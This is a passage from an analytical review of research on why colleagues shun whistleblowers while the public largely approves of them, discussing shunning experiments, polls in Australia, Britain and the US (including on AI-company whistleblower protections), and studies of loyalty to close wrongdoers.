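Sommerfeldt, an accounting researcher, tested the same fear in a setting closer to a workplace. He asked 227 business students to imagine installing sprinklers for a landscaping company with three colleagues called David, Kevin and John. The company asked all its staff to report misconduct. A teammate reported David, and the manager took David off the job. In the scenario, the students had neither seen nor reported the misconduct. They then chose how many of the remaining 30 hours to work with Kevin, with John and alone.

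The 77 students who knew that Kevin was the whistleblower and that the company paid nothing for reports gave him 9.3 hours on average. They gave John, a neutral colleague, 12.3 hours and chose to spend 8.4 hours alone. Kevin thus received about a quarter less time than John. That is a real penalty but far from ostracism, since the average student still chose to spend more time with him than alone. When the company offered a $300 reward for reporting, Kevin's share fell to 7.8 hours.

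Other students knew that either Kevin or John had reported David, but not which. When the company paid no reward, they gave each man 10.3 hours. Sommerfeldt concludes that secrecy had spread the avoidance to everyone, because John received less than he did when students knew he was not the whistleblower. The hours alone are poor evidence for that. Students who knew who the whistleblower was spent a total of 21.6 hours with their colleagues, only slightly more than the 20.5 hours spent by students who did not know. Most of the students who did not know gave each man 10 hours and kept 10 for themselves, as anyone might with no reason to prefer either.

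Sommerfeldt recognised the problem with even splits and ran a follow-up with 156 accounting students. The imagined team had seven members, including the student. After David's removal, students chose up to three people for the next job, either from the five remaining colleagues or from outside the team. Students who knew that Kevin was the whistleblower picked an average of 2.45 current colleagues, compared with 1.73 among those who did not know who it was. An even split could not produce this result, so it is much better evidence that secrecy spreads suspicion. Students who knew could avoid Kevin and still fill all three places with familiar people, while the others had to choose outsiders to be sure of avoiding him.

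Students in the follow-up also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether all their colleagues were likely to be whistleblowers in future. The average was 4.7 when the whistleblower's identity was secret and 3.9 when it was known. This rating is the closest these experiments come to measuring the fear of future reports directly. Sommerfeldt estimates that expecting future reports accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.72 difference in colleagues chosen, or roughly a seventh. The true share could be larger, because a single question measures fear imperfectly, but much of the avoidance probably had another cause, such as discomfort at not knowing whom one is working with.

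In December 2025, Sommerfeldt listed a revised version of the work, *Who Gets Stitches?* (2025), as forthcoming in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. It reports the same pattern across the two experiments, but its abstract puts a little more weight on how people see the group. According to Sommerfeldt, people who don't know who reported the wrongdoing view their colleagues less as separate individuals.

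The result complicates the case for confidentiality. A secret report protects the whistleblower from being singled out and shunned, but it also makes team members a little warier of one another. Sommerfeldt suggests that some companies might do better to disclose the whistleblower's identity and build a strong ethical culture. That seems unwise on this evidence, because the experiments measured willingness to work together but not the harm that a known whistleblower may suffer.

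People who have done nothing wrong can still fear reports, because they could be falsely accused. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, studied pairs of a manager, who could embezzle money from a third party, and an employee, who could trigger an investigation. The two also played a game in which they could gain by trusting each other. In an earlier version of this work, summarised by Sommerfeldt, false reports made managers less willing to cooperate. This effect was strongest when the rules insured employees against retaliation and managers had to decide whether to cooperate before learning of any report. The finding concerns managers, but an honest colleague who thinks a whistleblower is careless with accusations has the same reason to keep away.

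### Reproach

A person who refuses to go along with something wrong makes it harder for everyone else to say they had no choice. On this explanation, colleagues resent the whistleblower because they feel judged. They may feel this even if the whistleblower has never criticized them.

The main evidence comes from social psychologists who study "moral rebels", people who refuse on principle to do what others have done. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) first asked some participants to make a speech that contradicted their own views. Those who made the speech disliked a person who had refused on principle, while participants who had not been asked to make it preferred the refuser to someone who had obeyed.

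Another of their experiments, described in *Do-gooder derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011), used a detective task. Participants looked at a line-up of burglary suspects in which the evidence pointed to the only Black man. They then evaluated a supposed earlier participant, who had either accused him or refused to choose and called the task offensive. Participants who had not done the task themselves liked the refuser better, but those who had just accused the Black suspect liked the refuser less.

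Two further results suggest that the hostility came from feeling reproached. Participants who disliked the refuser tended to think the refuser would dislike them. Participants were also less hostile when they had a chance to affirm their own worth in some other way, which should make an imagined insult easier to bear. Fear of being reported cannot explain the hostility, because the refuser did not report anyone. Nor can lost pay or pressure from managers, because participants were rating a stranger in a laboratory.

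These findings about rebels are hard to extend to whistleblowers, because the refuser in these experiments only declined to take part, whereas a whistleblower tells someone who may act. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) similarly distinguishes whistleblowers, who typically tell people who do not know about a clear wrong, from moral objectors, who challenge a more doubtful practice in front of people who are often complicit in it. Colleagues who knew and kept quiet should therefore feel most reproached by a whistleblower, while those who learn of the wrongdoing from the report should hardly feel reproached.

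Sommerfeldt's students had not seen David do anything wrong, so they had no reason to take Kevin's report as a reproach for staying silent, yet they still gave Kevin less time. People can therefore mildly avoid someone who reports wrongdoing without feeling reproached. The honest voters in Reuben and Stephenson's game are harder to interpret, because some of them may have watched others lie and said nothing. A player who did report could make those voters uncomfortable, even though they had been honest about their own points.

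Wellman and colleagues also found that reactions depend on who objects. They ran three experiments:

- Working people recalled a time when they had failed to act on a co-worker's questionable behaviour, and described another co-worker who had either objected or gone along with it.

- Online participants encountered someone who refused to do a hiring task with racist and sexist undertones.

- Members of a virtual team in a laboratory dealt with a teammate who refused to finish a business case because of concerns about child labour.

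Observers saw objectors as colder than people who complied, but the difference was smaller when the objector held a senior position. Junior objectors also faced more hostility, such as insults, pressure and unfriendly behaviour. In the laboratory experiment, this hostility appeared in participants' actions as well as their stated intentions.

According to the researchers, this happens because people expect those in charge to take moral stands and juniors to follow instructions. A junior who objects seems to be stepping out of line, and people read that as unfriendliness. If observers only disliked being shown up, a principled boss should annoy them about as much as a principled trainee. The finding also fits one from the Australian and New Zealand surveys, where colleagues treated staff better if reporting was part of their job. An auditor who reports a false invoice is doing what the job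 requires, and few people will take it as a comment on their own character.

### Managers and stigma

In the Australian and Korean surveys, managers and colleagues tended to turn on the same whistleblowers, which gives some reason to think that colleagues follow their managers. The experiments help test whether people turn on whistleblowers without a manager's example, since none of them gives participants a manager to imitate.

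Colleagues apparently keep some distance from a whistleblower even without a hostile manager. Reuben and Stephenson's game had no managers. In Sommerfeldt's experiments, management had asked everyone to report misconduct and had acted on the whistleblower Kevin's report, but students still avoided him.

A manager could still make things much worse. Three fewer hours on a sprinkler job is a mild penalty, whereas Korean whistleblowers described being ignored or excluded every week. Perhaps many colleagues are already slightly wary of whistleblowers and take a manager's hostility as a sign that they can act on that wariness without consequences. This would explain why the surveys found harsher treatment than the experiments did, but it is a guess. Testing it would require an experiment in which some participants see a manager snub the whistleblower and others see the manager offer support.

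Colleagues may also fear stigma by association. They may like the whistleblower and have nothing to hide, but worry about what others will think if they have lunch together. One whistleblower, whom Sommerfeldt quotes from an earlier interview study, felt that colleagues treated him as if he were "contagious or radioactive". He guessed that somebody had warned them he would report anyone who spent time with him. His colleagues may therefore have feared being reported, even though their behavior looked like stigma.

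The experiments do not test stigma well, because participants had little reason to worry about an audience. Reuben and Stephenson's players were anonymous, and no manager in Sommerfeldt's story was watching to see who chose Kevin. Colleagues can therefore shun someone even when they do not fear for their own reputation. We do not know how much more they would do it if the boss were watching. The effect could be large in a small office, where everybody can see who sits with whom.

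### Pay and standing

Colleagues sometimes resent a report for financial reasons, which are enough to explain their anger without a theory of moral psychology. Boisjoly's colleagues, for example, resented his testimony because it put Thiokol's NASA contract at risk.

The experiments show that people will shun a whistleblower even when they have nothing to lose from a report. Honest players in Reuben and Stephenson's game could not lose a point through a report, and Kevin's report did not harm Sommerfeldt's students. An applicant's record of reporting multiplied the odds of a veto by about 2.8 among players who had lied in every recent round and by about 2.2 among those who had not lied at all. These figures are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

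The stakes in the game were too small to show that money matters little. Two committed liars in a group of two could make 225 points each in every round, compared with the 150 that an honest player in a full group could expect, a difference of 50 cents at the game's exchange rate. An engineer with a mortgage and a specialised skill stands to lose far more if a plant closes. Sommerfeldt expects colleagues to avoid a whistleblower more if the misconduct had benefited them and less if it had harmed them, but he excluded both situations from his experiments.

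In the surveys, Australian and New Zealand colleagues treated reporters worse when more people had been involved in the wrongdoing, and this link was stronger for colleagues than for managers. When ten people have padded their expenses, all ten and their friends may suffer for the report. Those ten also have the most to fear from another report and the most reason to feel reproached, so the finding fits at least three of the explanations equally well.

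Reputation is harder to study than pay, and none of these experiments gave participants a shared reputation to lose. A report can embarrass a whole department, including staff who had no part in the wrongdoing. If a hospital becomes known for one dangerous surgeon, other hospitals may be more wary of hiring its nurses.

### From students to real teams

The experiments separate two of the explanations fairly well. Players in Reuben and Stephenson's game rejected applicants who might report them in future, although most had no past dealings with those applicants to resent. Participants in Monin's detective task resented someone who could not report them at all. Fear of being reported and a feeling of reproach can therefore each turn people against someone without the other, and without a hostile manager or a threat to anyone's salary.

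Disloyalty and fear are still hard to separate as reasons for shunning a whistleblower. A colleague who reports a thief has broken ranks and has also shown that they might report someone else, so Curtis and colleagues' participants could have had either in mind. To separate the two, researchers would need a whistleblower who cannot report anyone else, for instance because they are about to move to a job where they will see nothing of the team's work. If people shunned that person as much as one who could report others, fear could not be the main reason.

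How far this research applies to real teams depends partly on who took part. The students in Sommerfeldt's main experiment were 19.6 years old on average. About 78% had some work experience, and he got essentially the same results when he analysed only those students. That is somewhat reassuring, but people that age may have had only summer jobs, and few have worked in one department for years.

A bigger limitation is that the participants had no history with the whistleblower. Real colleagues may know that she is fair and careful, and that she raised the problem privately three times before reporting it, which ought to make them less likely to shun her. In the Korean study, colleagues bullied whistleblowers slightly less when they understood the reasons for the report. Sommerfeldt also thinks a strong friendship could reduce the avoidance, though he notes that some whistleblowers Kenny interviewed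 lost people they had considered close friends.

Other features of real workplaces could make shunning worse. Reuben and Stephenson's players could refuse to admit someone, but they could not dismiss a member or leave for a friendlier group. The researchers point out that selection might be much stronger where people can do these things. Liars in a real firm may also promote one another. A player whom no group would accept went without points for six rounds at most, whereas a specialist in a small industry may meet the same few employers for decades.

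Reuben and Stephenson measured choices that cost money, and Wellman's team recorded some actual hostility, but Curtis and Sommerfeldt asked people what they would do, which is less direct evidence of how they behave. A student who gives Kevin three hours fewer on a screen does not have to see him. In real life, the same student might be kinder, or might find it easier than expected to stop replying to his messages.

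The results are still compatible with the Australian staff survey, in which far more whistleblowers said co-workers had treated them well than badly. A quarter less time is an average, so most students may have treated the two men alike while a minority avoided Kevin almost entirely. Whistleblowers may also not notice mild avoidance, for instance when colleagues choose other partners for the next project but stay pleasant in the corridor.

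## What polls show about public approval of whistleblowers

In polls of the general public in Australia, Britain and the United States going back to 2012, around four in five people usually answer questions about whistleblowers favourably, and few are hostile. But most of the questions are about laws or principles, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

### Australia

The newest general poll is from The Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,502 Australians in March 2026. In its report, *Polling*, 81% said that whistleblowers make Australia a better place, 3% said they make it worse, and 87% wanted stronger legal protection for them.

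The Australia Institute had asked 1,002 people similar questions for *Polling* (2023) and 2,009 people for *Polling* (2025), which also gives results from 2021.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers make Australia better | 75% | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Whistleblowers make Australia worse | 9% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Support stronger legal protection | 73% | 84% | 86% | 87% |
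| Support a whistleblower protection authority | – | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| Support rewards for exposing corporate wrongdoing | – | 62% | 65% | 63% |

The five-point rise in the first row between 2023 and 2025 is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. The jump in support for legal protection between 2021 and 2023 is harder to interpret because the wording changed. Before asking the question in 2021, pollsters told respondents that 80% of Australians who blow the whistle at work suffer retaliation. That number probably came from Griffith University's figure for "repercussions", a broader category than retaliation. In 2023 and 2025, pollsters said that a "high proportion" suffer direct damage, such as harassment or demotion, and that some lose their jobs.

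Both introductions give people only a reason to say yes. Someone who has just heard that employers sack whistleblowers will find it awkward to oppose protecting them. The question about a better or worse place is a fairer measure of approval, since it came with only a short definition of a whistleblower as someone who reports "potential wrongdoing that isn't already being addressed". Even that definition assumes nobody was already dealing with the problem, which the employer might well dispute.

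Australians were much less sure about whistleblowing when pollsters set it against something else they value. In 2023, pollsters mentioned the special secrecy laws on national security and asked whether people who go public with possible wrongdoing in that field generally strengthen or weaken national security. Only 44% said strengthen, while 26% said weaken and 30% didn't know. This isn't a direct measure of approval, because a respondent could think that a disclosure weakened security but was still right.

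The institute also asked about two real whistleblowers. Richard Boyle had exposed unethical debt collection at the tax office, and David McBride had disclosed alleged war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan. In 2023, 71% wanted the government to end Boyle's prosecution and 64% wanted it to end McBride's. By 2025 a court had sentenced McBride to nearly six years in jail, and 68% agreed that the government should pardon him. Support for particular whistleblowers is better evidence of the approval gap than support for whistleblowers in general. But each time, pollsters told respondents that inquiries had confirmed the man's concerns, whereas colleagues usually have to decide how to treat a whistleblower long before any inquiry reports.

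### Britain, and what people think others believe

The most revealing British survey dates from October 2012, when the polling company ComRes questioned 2,000 British adults online for the University of Greenwich, whose business school funded the research. Just over half belonged to an organisation, mostly as employees.

When respondents chose between two statements about what should happen in British society, 81% said that anyone who exposes serious wrongdoing should be supported, even if they have to disclose inside information. Only 6% said that people who reveal inside information should be punished, even if they expose serious wrongdoing. But when ComRes asked whether speaking up in this way is "generally acceptable" in British society, only 47% said it was, 32% said it was generally unacceptable, and the rest chose neither or didn't know. At least 34% of the sample therefore supported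 whistleblowers without thinking that British society accepts what they do.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it. The mistaken belief can sustain itself. Suppose that eight of the ten people in an office think a colleague was right to report their manager, but each of the eight believes that most of the others disapprove. All eight avoid her to stay out of trouble, and each takes the others' distance as proof that they disapprove.

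The Greenwich figures fit this account but do not prove it. Because the first question offered only support or punishment, people who merely opposed punishment may have chosen support. A better comparison comes from the question in which ComRes asked respondents for their own view, where 71% found it acceptable to reveal inside information about serious wrongdoing by the people in charge of an organisation. Using that figure cuts the gap from 34 points to 24.

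Respondents may also have been right about British society, which includes employers and courts as well as the people who answer polls. Anyone who had watched a firm sack a whistleblower could reasonably say that society doesn't accept whistleblowing. Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the research, concluded that people think society is less supportive than it should be. They could think this without misjudging public opinion. Researchers could test directly whether people misjudge it by asking them to guess what percentage of Britons support whistleblowers and comparing their guesses with the true figure.

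In the survey, approval also depended on who did wrong. Some 70% of respondents found it acceptable to reveal wrongdoing by other staff, almost the same as for people in charge, but the share who called it *highly* acceptable fell from 56% to 44%. When the wrongdoer was a family member or personal friend in the organisation, 58% found it acceptable and 32% highly acceptable. The share who found it unacceptable was 18%, against 16% for people in charge, while "neither" and "don't know" rose from 13% to 23%. The question about family and friends is about as close as the survey gets to a colleague's position, though the wording doesn't make clear whether the friend is the whistleblower's or the respondent's.

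Support for going public was also conditional. Although 88% thought whistleblowers should be able to use the media or the internet at some point, half of those would allow it only as a last resort.

A newer British poll asked people what they would do themselves. YouGov surveyed 2,121 adults in June 2025 for *Attitudes to Whistleblowing* (2025), a report by the charity Protect, formerly Public Concern at Work. If they saw wrongdoing at work that affected others, 61% would tell a manager and 3% would go to the press. Between 7% and 10% of each age group would prefer to report openly, without minding who knew their name. Fear of losing their job would deter 44%, and fear of putting other people's jobs at risk 20%. So although Britons broadly approve of whistleblowers, most would not want anyone to know they were one. YouGov's question about names did not separate managers from colleagues or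 the public, so respondents may have been thinking more of managers.

### The United States

In a September 2020 Marist poll of American adults for Whistleblower Network News, 86% of likely voters wanted stronger legal protection for federal employees who report fraud in government programmes, and 81% thought Congress should prioritise protecting employees who report corporate fraud. The National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, has cited the poll in its more recent campaign for a law to protect AI whistleblowers, which suggests that campaigners have no newer American poll on whistleblowers in general.

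This support looks less intense in the other answers. *Overwhelming Public Support Among Likely Voters For Increased Whistleblower Protections* (Schweller, 2020) reports that little more than a quarter of Americans wanted Congress to treat corporate whistleblowers as an immediate priority. Among likely voters, 44% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed stronger laws for these whistleblowers, and 3% said they would be less likely. Most of the rest presumably approve of whistleblowers but vote on other issues.

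### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Polls about AI whistleblowers are few, and the three clearest readings all come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI. Each found 69% in favour of protecting them:

- In June 2024, 69% of 1,481 American voters supported making it illegal for an AI company to retaliate against an employee who leaks information to the public suggesting that the company is compromising safety, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*.

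- In August 2024, the institute asked 1,000 Californian voters about SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that 69% wanted its whistleblower protections to cover contractors and any safety concern. Only 17% preferred to cover direct employees alone, and only when they reported violations of a company's own safety policy.

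- In June 2026, 69% of 1,007 likely voters supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, and 14% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

The percentages probably match by coincidence, since the questions are quite different. The first result is notable because it concerns leaks to the public, which the law usually protects less than reports to an authority.

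The 2026 question is the best of the three, because respondents read an argument on each side before answering. They read that supporters say employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems, and that opponents say the bill could lead to costly legal disputes and let employees leak company secrets "under the guise of safety concerns". Despite this serious objection, a large majority backed the bill, including 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The description of the bill was less neutral, because it stated as fact that non-disclosure agreements, which bind staff to secrecy, currently prevent many AI employees from speaking out.

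All three questions are about what the law should allow. A voter could want to protect AI researchers from being fired and still doubt most of what they say about the dangers of AI.

### Wording and sponsors

Australian pollsters mentioned only the harm that whistleblowers suffer, whereas the American voters also heard the case against the bill, so the 69% does not show that people care less about AI whistleblowers than about others. The same American poll suggests how much this difference can matter. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), three statements about keeping AI under control, presented without objections, won between 82% and 86% agreement, while proposals presented with arguments on both sides mostly won between 55% and 71%. The statements and proposals also differed in content, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

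The alternatives a poll offers can matter even more. In that poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The Greenwich question had a similar weakness. If ComRes had added a third option, such as supporting people only if they had tried official channels first, many of the 81% might have chosen it. The number of people who would allow media disclosure only as a last resort supports this.

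Most of these polls also had sponsors with a cause. The Australia Institute developed its questions with the Human Rights Law Centre and the Whistleblower Justice Fund, which both support whistleblowers. Stephen Kohn, who hailed the Marist results as proof of public demand for action, is a whistleblower lawyer and a contributing editor of the outlet that commissioned them. The AI Policy Institute describes its task as "to both gauge and shape public opinion". Sponsors choose what to ask and which results to put in the headline, though this doesn't mean that anyone invented the numbers.

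After critics objected to polls showing support for SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new one with an economist who opposed the bill. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten Californian voters still supported it, compared with 65% in the institute's own August poll. The earlier wording had apparently not inflated support by much, although the new poll measured support for the whole bill and is little evidence of support for the whistleblower provisions. The Greenwich survey, which a university paid for, is also reassuring because it found about as much support as the campaigners' polls did.

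The distant public's approval is probably real. Biased wording might account for ten or twenty percentage points of it, but it could hardly explain a ratio of 81 to 3.

### Would the same people hire a whistleblower?

People can want to protect whistleblowers without liking them, just as many people support the right to strike but are annoyed by actual strikes. Believing that whistleblowers make the country better is more favorable, but it is still a judgment about their effect. A manager can believe it and also think that a particular whistleblower would be exhausting to manage.

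People's predictions about whether they would report wrongdoing are not very reliable either. In a poll for New Zealand's ombudsman, 84% said they would tell their employer if they witnessed serious wrongdoing at work, but 50% of those who had witnessed some said they had reported it, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Increase in awareness of whistleblowing legislation*. The two groups are not the same people, and some of the real cases may have been less clear-cut than the ones respondents imagined. But people are probably not much better at predicting how they would treat a whistleblower, especially as only 48% thought it would be safe for them to report wrongdoing themselves.

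None of the polls described here shows how many people would hire a known whistleblower or be happy to sit next to one, and few studies have examined hiring directly. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on shunning. In Reuben and Stephenson's game, players were more likely to veto applicants who had reported liars, but many of those players were liars themselves, and a firm with nothing to hide might choose differently.

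Pollsters could fill part of this gap cheaply. Since the 1920s, sociologists have measured prejudice by asking whether people would accept a member of some group as a neighbour, a workmate or a relative by marriage. Asking the same questions about "someone who reported their last employer to a regulator" would at least make respondents imagine a whistleblower in their own lives, although they might still give the answer that sounds decent.

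A field experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers who study racial discrimination send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, then count the replies. A study of whistleblowers could have one applicant in each pair mention having reported fraud at a previous job. But few real whistleblowers would put that on an application, and an employer might mark the applicant down for poor judgment in mentioning it. Employers more often find out from a reference or an online search, and those are much harder to fake.

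## Does distance from the workplace explain the difference?

The simplest explanation for the approval gap is that strangers can admire a whistleblower at no cost and colleagues can't. Colleagues know the accused, depend on the same employer and have to face everyone the next morning, whereas someone answering a poll has none of these problems. Laid out as an argument, the explanation has four premises:

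1. Colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly.

2. The distant public approves of whistleblowers.

3. Colleagues and the public are responding to the same kind of act.

4. Closeness to the people involved causes the difference.

All four need qualifying, and the claim that both groups respond to the same kind of act needs it most.

### How harsh colleagues are and how approving the public is

It is too strong to say that colleagues "often" shun whistleblowers. In the largest Australian staff survey, about one whistleblower in ten said co-workers had treated them badly, and more than three times as many said co-workers had treated them well.

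Even the one-in-ten figure doesn't show that colleagues are harsher than strangers, because workplace surveys give a share of whistleblowers, while polls give a share of the people who judge them. In 2026, 3% of Australians told pollsters that whistleblowers make the country worse. If 3% of colleagues were also hostile, and hostile people were scattered at random, about a quarter of whistleblowers with ten colleagues would have at least one hostile colleague (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). Colleagues as friendly as the public could therefore lead to more complaints than the survey found.

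But one unfriendly person cannot account for the worst cases. The external whistleblowers in Korea said that colleagues ignored or excluded them at least once a week on average. The argument also does not require that colleagues often shun whistleblowers, only that they treat a known whistleblower worse than strangers would. That is plausible on this evidence, but the surveys do not measure it.

Some evidence suggests that people admire whistleblowers themselves, as well as supporting laws to protect them. Kellogg Insight (2024) describes studies in which participants learned about an employee who either did or didn't turn in a friend for immoral behaviour. Future human-resources professionals rated the employee who reported the friend as more moral and more hirable. Reporting a friend is probably one of the hardest kinds of whistleblowing for a stranger to admire, so this is better evidence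 of admiration than answers to a question about legislation. But the participants did not have to consider that the friend might dispute the facts or retaliate.

Strangers value loyalty as well. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports that participants thought less of people who acted impartially than of people who favoured someone close to them, in scenarios that included matters of life and death. This is compatible with public admiration for whistleblowers if strangers expect loyalty to a friend in need but not to a friend who has done wrong. If so, public approval should be strong where the wrongdoing is clear and weaker where it is in doubt.

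### Whether both groups respond to the same act

Colleagues mostly see doubtful cases. In the second Australian study, only about one report in five concerned a matter of public interest with no personal or workplace grievance mixed in. The public tends to hear about a whistleblower after a journalist has judged the matter serious, and often after an inquiry has confirmed it.

This selection effect could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that colleagues and the public each have a 90% chance of approving of a serious, proven disclosure and a 50% chance of approving of a murky one. If a fifth of the reports colleagues see are serious and proven and the rest are murky, colleagues will approve 58% of the time. If the public hears only about the serious, proven ones, it will approve 90% of the time. That is a 32-point gap, even though both groups judge every case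 the same way.

Polls also measure what people say, while most of the evidence on colleagues concerns what they do, and people can be badly wrong about how they would act. In a laboratory experiment with 149 participants, 77% complied with an experimenter's unethical request and 9% reported it to a higher authority. Of 138 other people asked what they would do, only 4% thought they would comply.

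People also seem to misjudge what motivates whistleblowers. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study of 150 people from many professions. Participants expected features of the organisation to matter much more than they did, and poorly predicted the importance of loyalty and concern for others. Someone who overlooks loyalty when answering a poll may still feel it strongly when a teammate is in trouble.

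The two groups also overlap, because many people who answer polls have colleagues of their own. If four in five adults approve of whistleblowers, about four in five of a whistleblower's colleagues should too, unless those colleagues differ from adults in general.

The overlap between colleagues and the public is even clearer in the experiments on shunning. The people who said they would avoid an imagined whistleblower were online volunteers and students, members of the distant public whom researchers had asked to picture themselves as colleagues.

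So the gap may be between what each person believes in principle and what they do in practice. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) found that participants expected to protect someone close to them who had committed a crime more than they thought they should. The same people could sincerely have told a pollster that the law should apply equally to everyone.

Distance could still explain why people support whistleblowers in principle but shun them in practice. When the accountant praised whistleblowers to a pollster, he was talking about people far from him, while the woman he avoided sat at the next desk. But he had also gone from talking to acting, and either change could explain why he avoided her.

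One way to tell them apart is to ask people about cases close to home that don't require them to act. The Greenwich survey is a rough test of this kind. Its respondents approved less strongly of a disclosure when the wrongdoer was a relative or friend, though outright disapproval barely rose. Closeness apparently changes what people say as well as what they do.

The third premise is false as a description of the existing evidence, because the polls and the workplace surveys cover different acts and measure different kinds of response. A narrower claim could still be true, that people would judge and treat a whistleblower worse if the same case happened nearer to them.

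### When the wrongdoer is a friend

The largest body of experiments on closeness concerns closeness to the wrongdoer. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants. *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect* (Warren, 2019) describes the first study, in which each participant named nine people, ranging from distant acquaintances such as a postal worker to a romantic partner. Participants imagined seeing each person commit a crime, from an illegal download to a burglary, and said whether they would lie to a police officer who asked about it.

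Participants were more willing to lie for people they were close to, and the difference was greatest for the most serious crimes. A serious crime gives people more reason to report a friend, but they may care more about sparing the friend the heavier punishment it carries.

Later experiments have mostly agreed. *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 25 experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, all in the United States. It reports that the effect of closeness for severe acts is 0.9 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 82% of people judging someone close are more protective than the average person judging someone distant.

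Baldwin and colleagues then compared 361 Americans with 336 Japanese on a six-point scale, where a higher score meant more willingness to shield the wrongdoer from the police:

| | Someone close | Someone distant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4.51 | 3.45 | 1.06 |
| Japanese | 3.56 | 3.15 | 0.41 |

Closeness mattered in both countries but much less in Japan, where participants were also more likely to call reporting the loyal thing to do. To test whether social norms could cause such a difference, the researchers asked 941 Americans to imagine a human colony on a planet called Zorp. Some read that people on Zorp make decisions to benefit themselves and their friends, and others read that people there consider the whole colony. Those who read about the second norm were 0.36 points less protective of wrongdoers, and the drop was about the same for close and distant ones. Norms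 can therefore change how people respond to a crime even when their relationships stay the same, so two firms with equally friendly staff might treat whistleblowers quite differently.

Walter Sowden, one of the psychologists behind the ten studies, writes for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that participants also became more willing to tell the truth about a friend when they simply thought about the situation in the third person, using their own name instead of "I". The friendship and the crime were the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that some kind of distance affects the decision.

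The effect of closeness on moral judgment is less clear. In three of Weidman's studies, participants generally rated a crime as equally immoral whether someone close to them or an acquaintance committed it. But in *When the Ones We Love Misbehave*, participants judged people close to them more leniently, including for real misconduct that they recalled or reported day by day. If closeness softens judgment, colleagues and the public will disagree about whether a report was right, but if it only makes people less willing to act on their judgment, the two groups will agree in a poll and still behave differently.

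Closeness may also make an accusation harder to accept. Using questionnaires and recordings of brain activity, Berg, Kitayama and Kross (2021) found that any crime violated participants' expectations, but a crime by someone close violated them more. Participants imagined that they had witnessed the crimes, whereas a colleague who only hears about wrongdoing from a whistleblower can also deal with the surprise by disbelieving the accusation.

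All of this evidence concerns how people treat the wrongdoer. Someone who would lie to protect a friend might not punish the person who told the truth, though it is plausible that they would, since the whistleblower brought about what they wanted to prevent. Some experiments address this directly by varying how much a whistleblowing case concerned the participants. People disparaged the whistleblower when the case was highly relevant to them and thought well of the whistleblower when it was not.

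Colleagues may object more to the formal report than to the idea of acting against the wrongdoer. Weidman's participants often justified shielding someone by saying they would confront the person themselves. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five experiments with 2,170 people. Participants wanted the authorities to punish someone less if they were close to that person, but they were more likely to confront the person directly and impose their own punishment. A colleague who would have spoken privately to the accused may think the whistleblower should have done the same. A newspaper reader cannot speak privately to an executive they have never met, so a formal report looks like the obvious thing to do.

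*The psychology of whistleblowing* (Dungan, Waytz and Young, 2015) describes the decision to report as a trade-off in which people report more readily the more they value fairness over loyalty. People with no ties to the workplace can favour fairness without being disloyal.

### Criticism that outsiders can hear

A whistleblower accuses particular people but often criticises a whole group as well. Research on group criticism seems at first to predict that colleagues would be the most tolerant audience. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) start from the intergroup sensitivity effect, the finding that people take criticism of their group less defensively from a fellow member than from an outsider. If so, a department should react less defensively to criticism from one of its own engineers than to the same points from a journalist.

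People's tolerance for a member's criticism of the group depends on who hears it. In *Keeping it in-house*, Hornsey found that people considered outsiders a less appropriate audience for such criticism than fellow members. In an experiment in *Keeping it to Ourselves*, people were more sensitive to a member's criticism and rated the speaker less favourably when the audience was outsiders rather than members.

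This fits the American finding that external whistleblowers suffer more retaliation than internal ones. It also gives colleagues a reason for resentment that the public lacks, because members of the public who read about the case are the outside audience. However, the people in these experiments had heard criticism of a group, which does not usually get anyone sacked. With a real accusation, the audience could have a larger effect, or fear for people's jobs could make that effect negligible.

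People may prefer internal critics partly for reasons unrelated to protecting their own group. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, studied how people react to criticism of groups they don't belong to, and gave social convention as part of the explanation. In the three experiments of *Rules of engagement*, participants preferred internal critics as a matter of principle, and even penalised members of their own group who criticised other groups. They thought internal critics were more constructive and more expert.

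The fourth premise faces a real difficulty, because the public may approve of whistleblowers partly for being insiders who know what they are talking about, and not only because the public has nothing to lose. Distance would then explain why strangers don't resent whistleblowers as colleagues do, but it would not fully explain why strangers admire them.

### Close-knit teams

Bergemann and Aven (2023) found in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* that whether friendly teams produce fewer whistleblowers depends on where the wrongdoer works. This suggests that closeness does not simply make people hostile to reporting.

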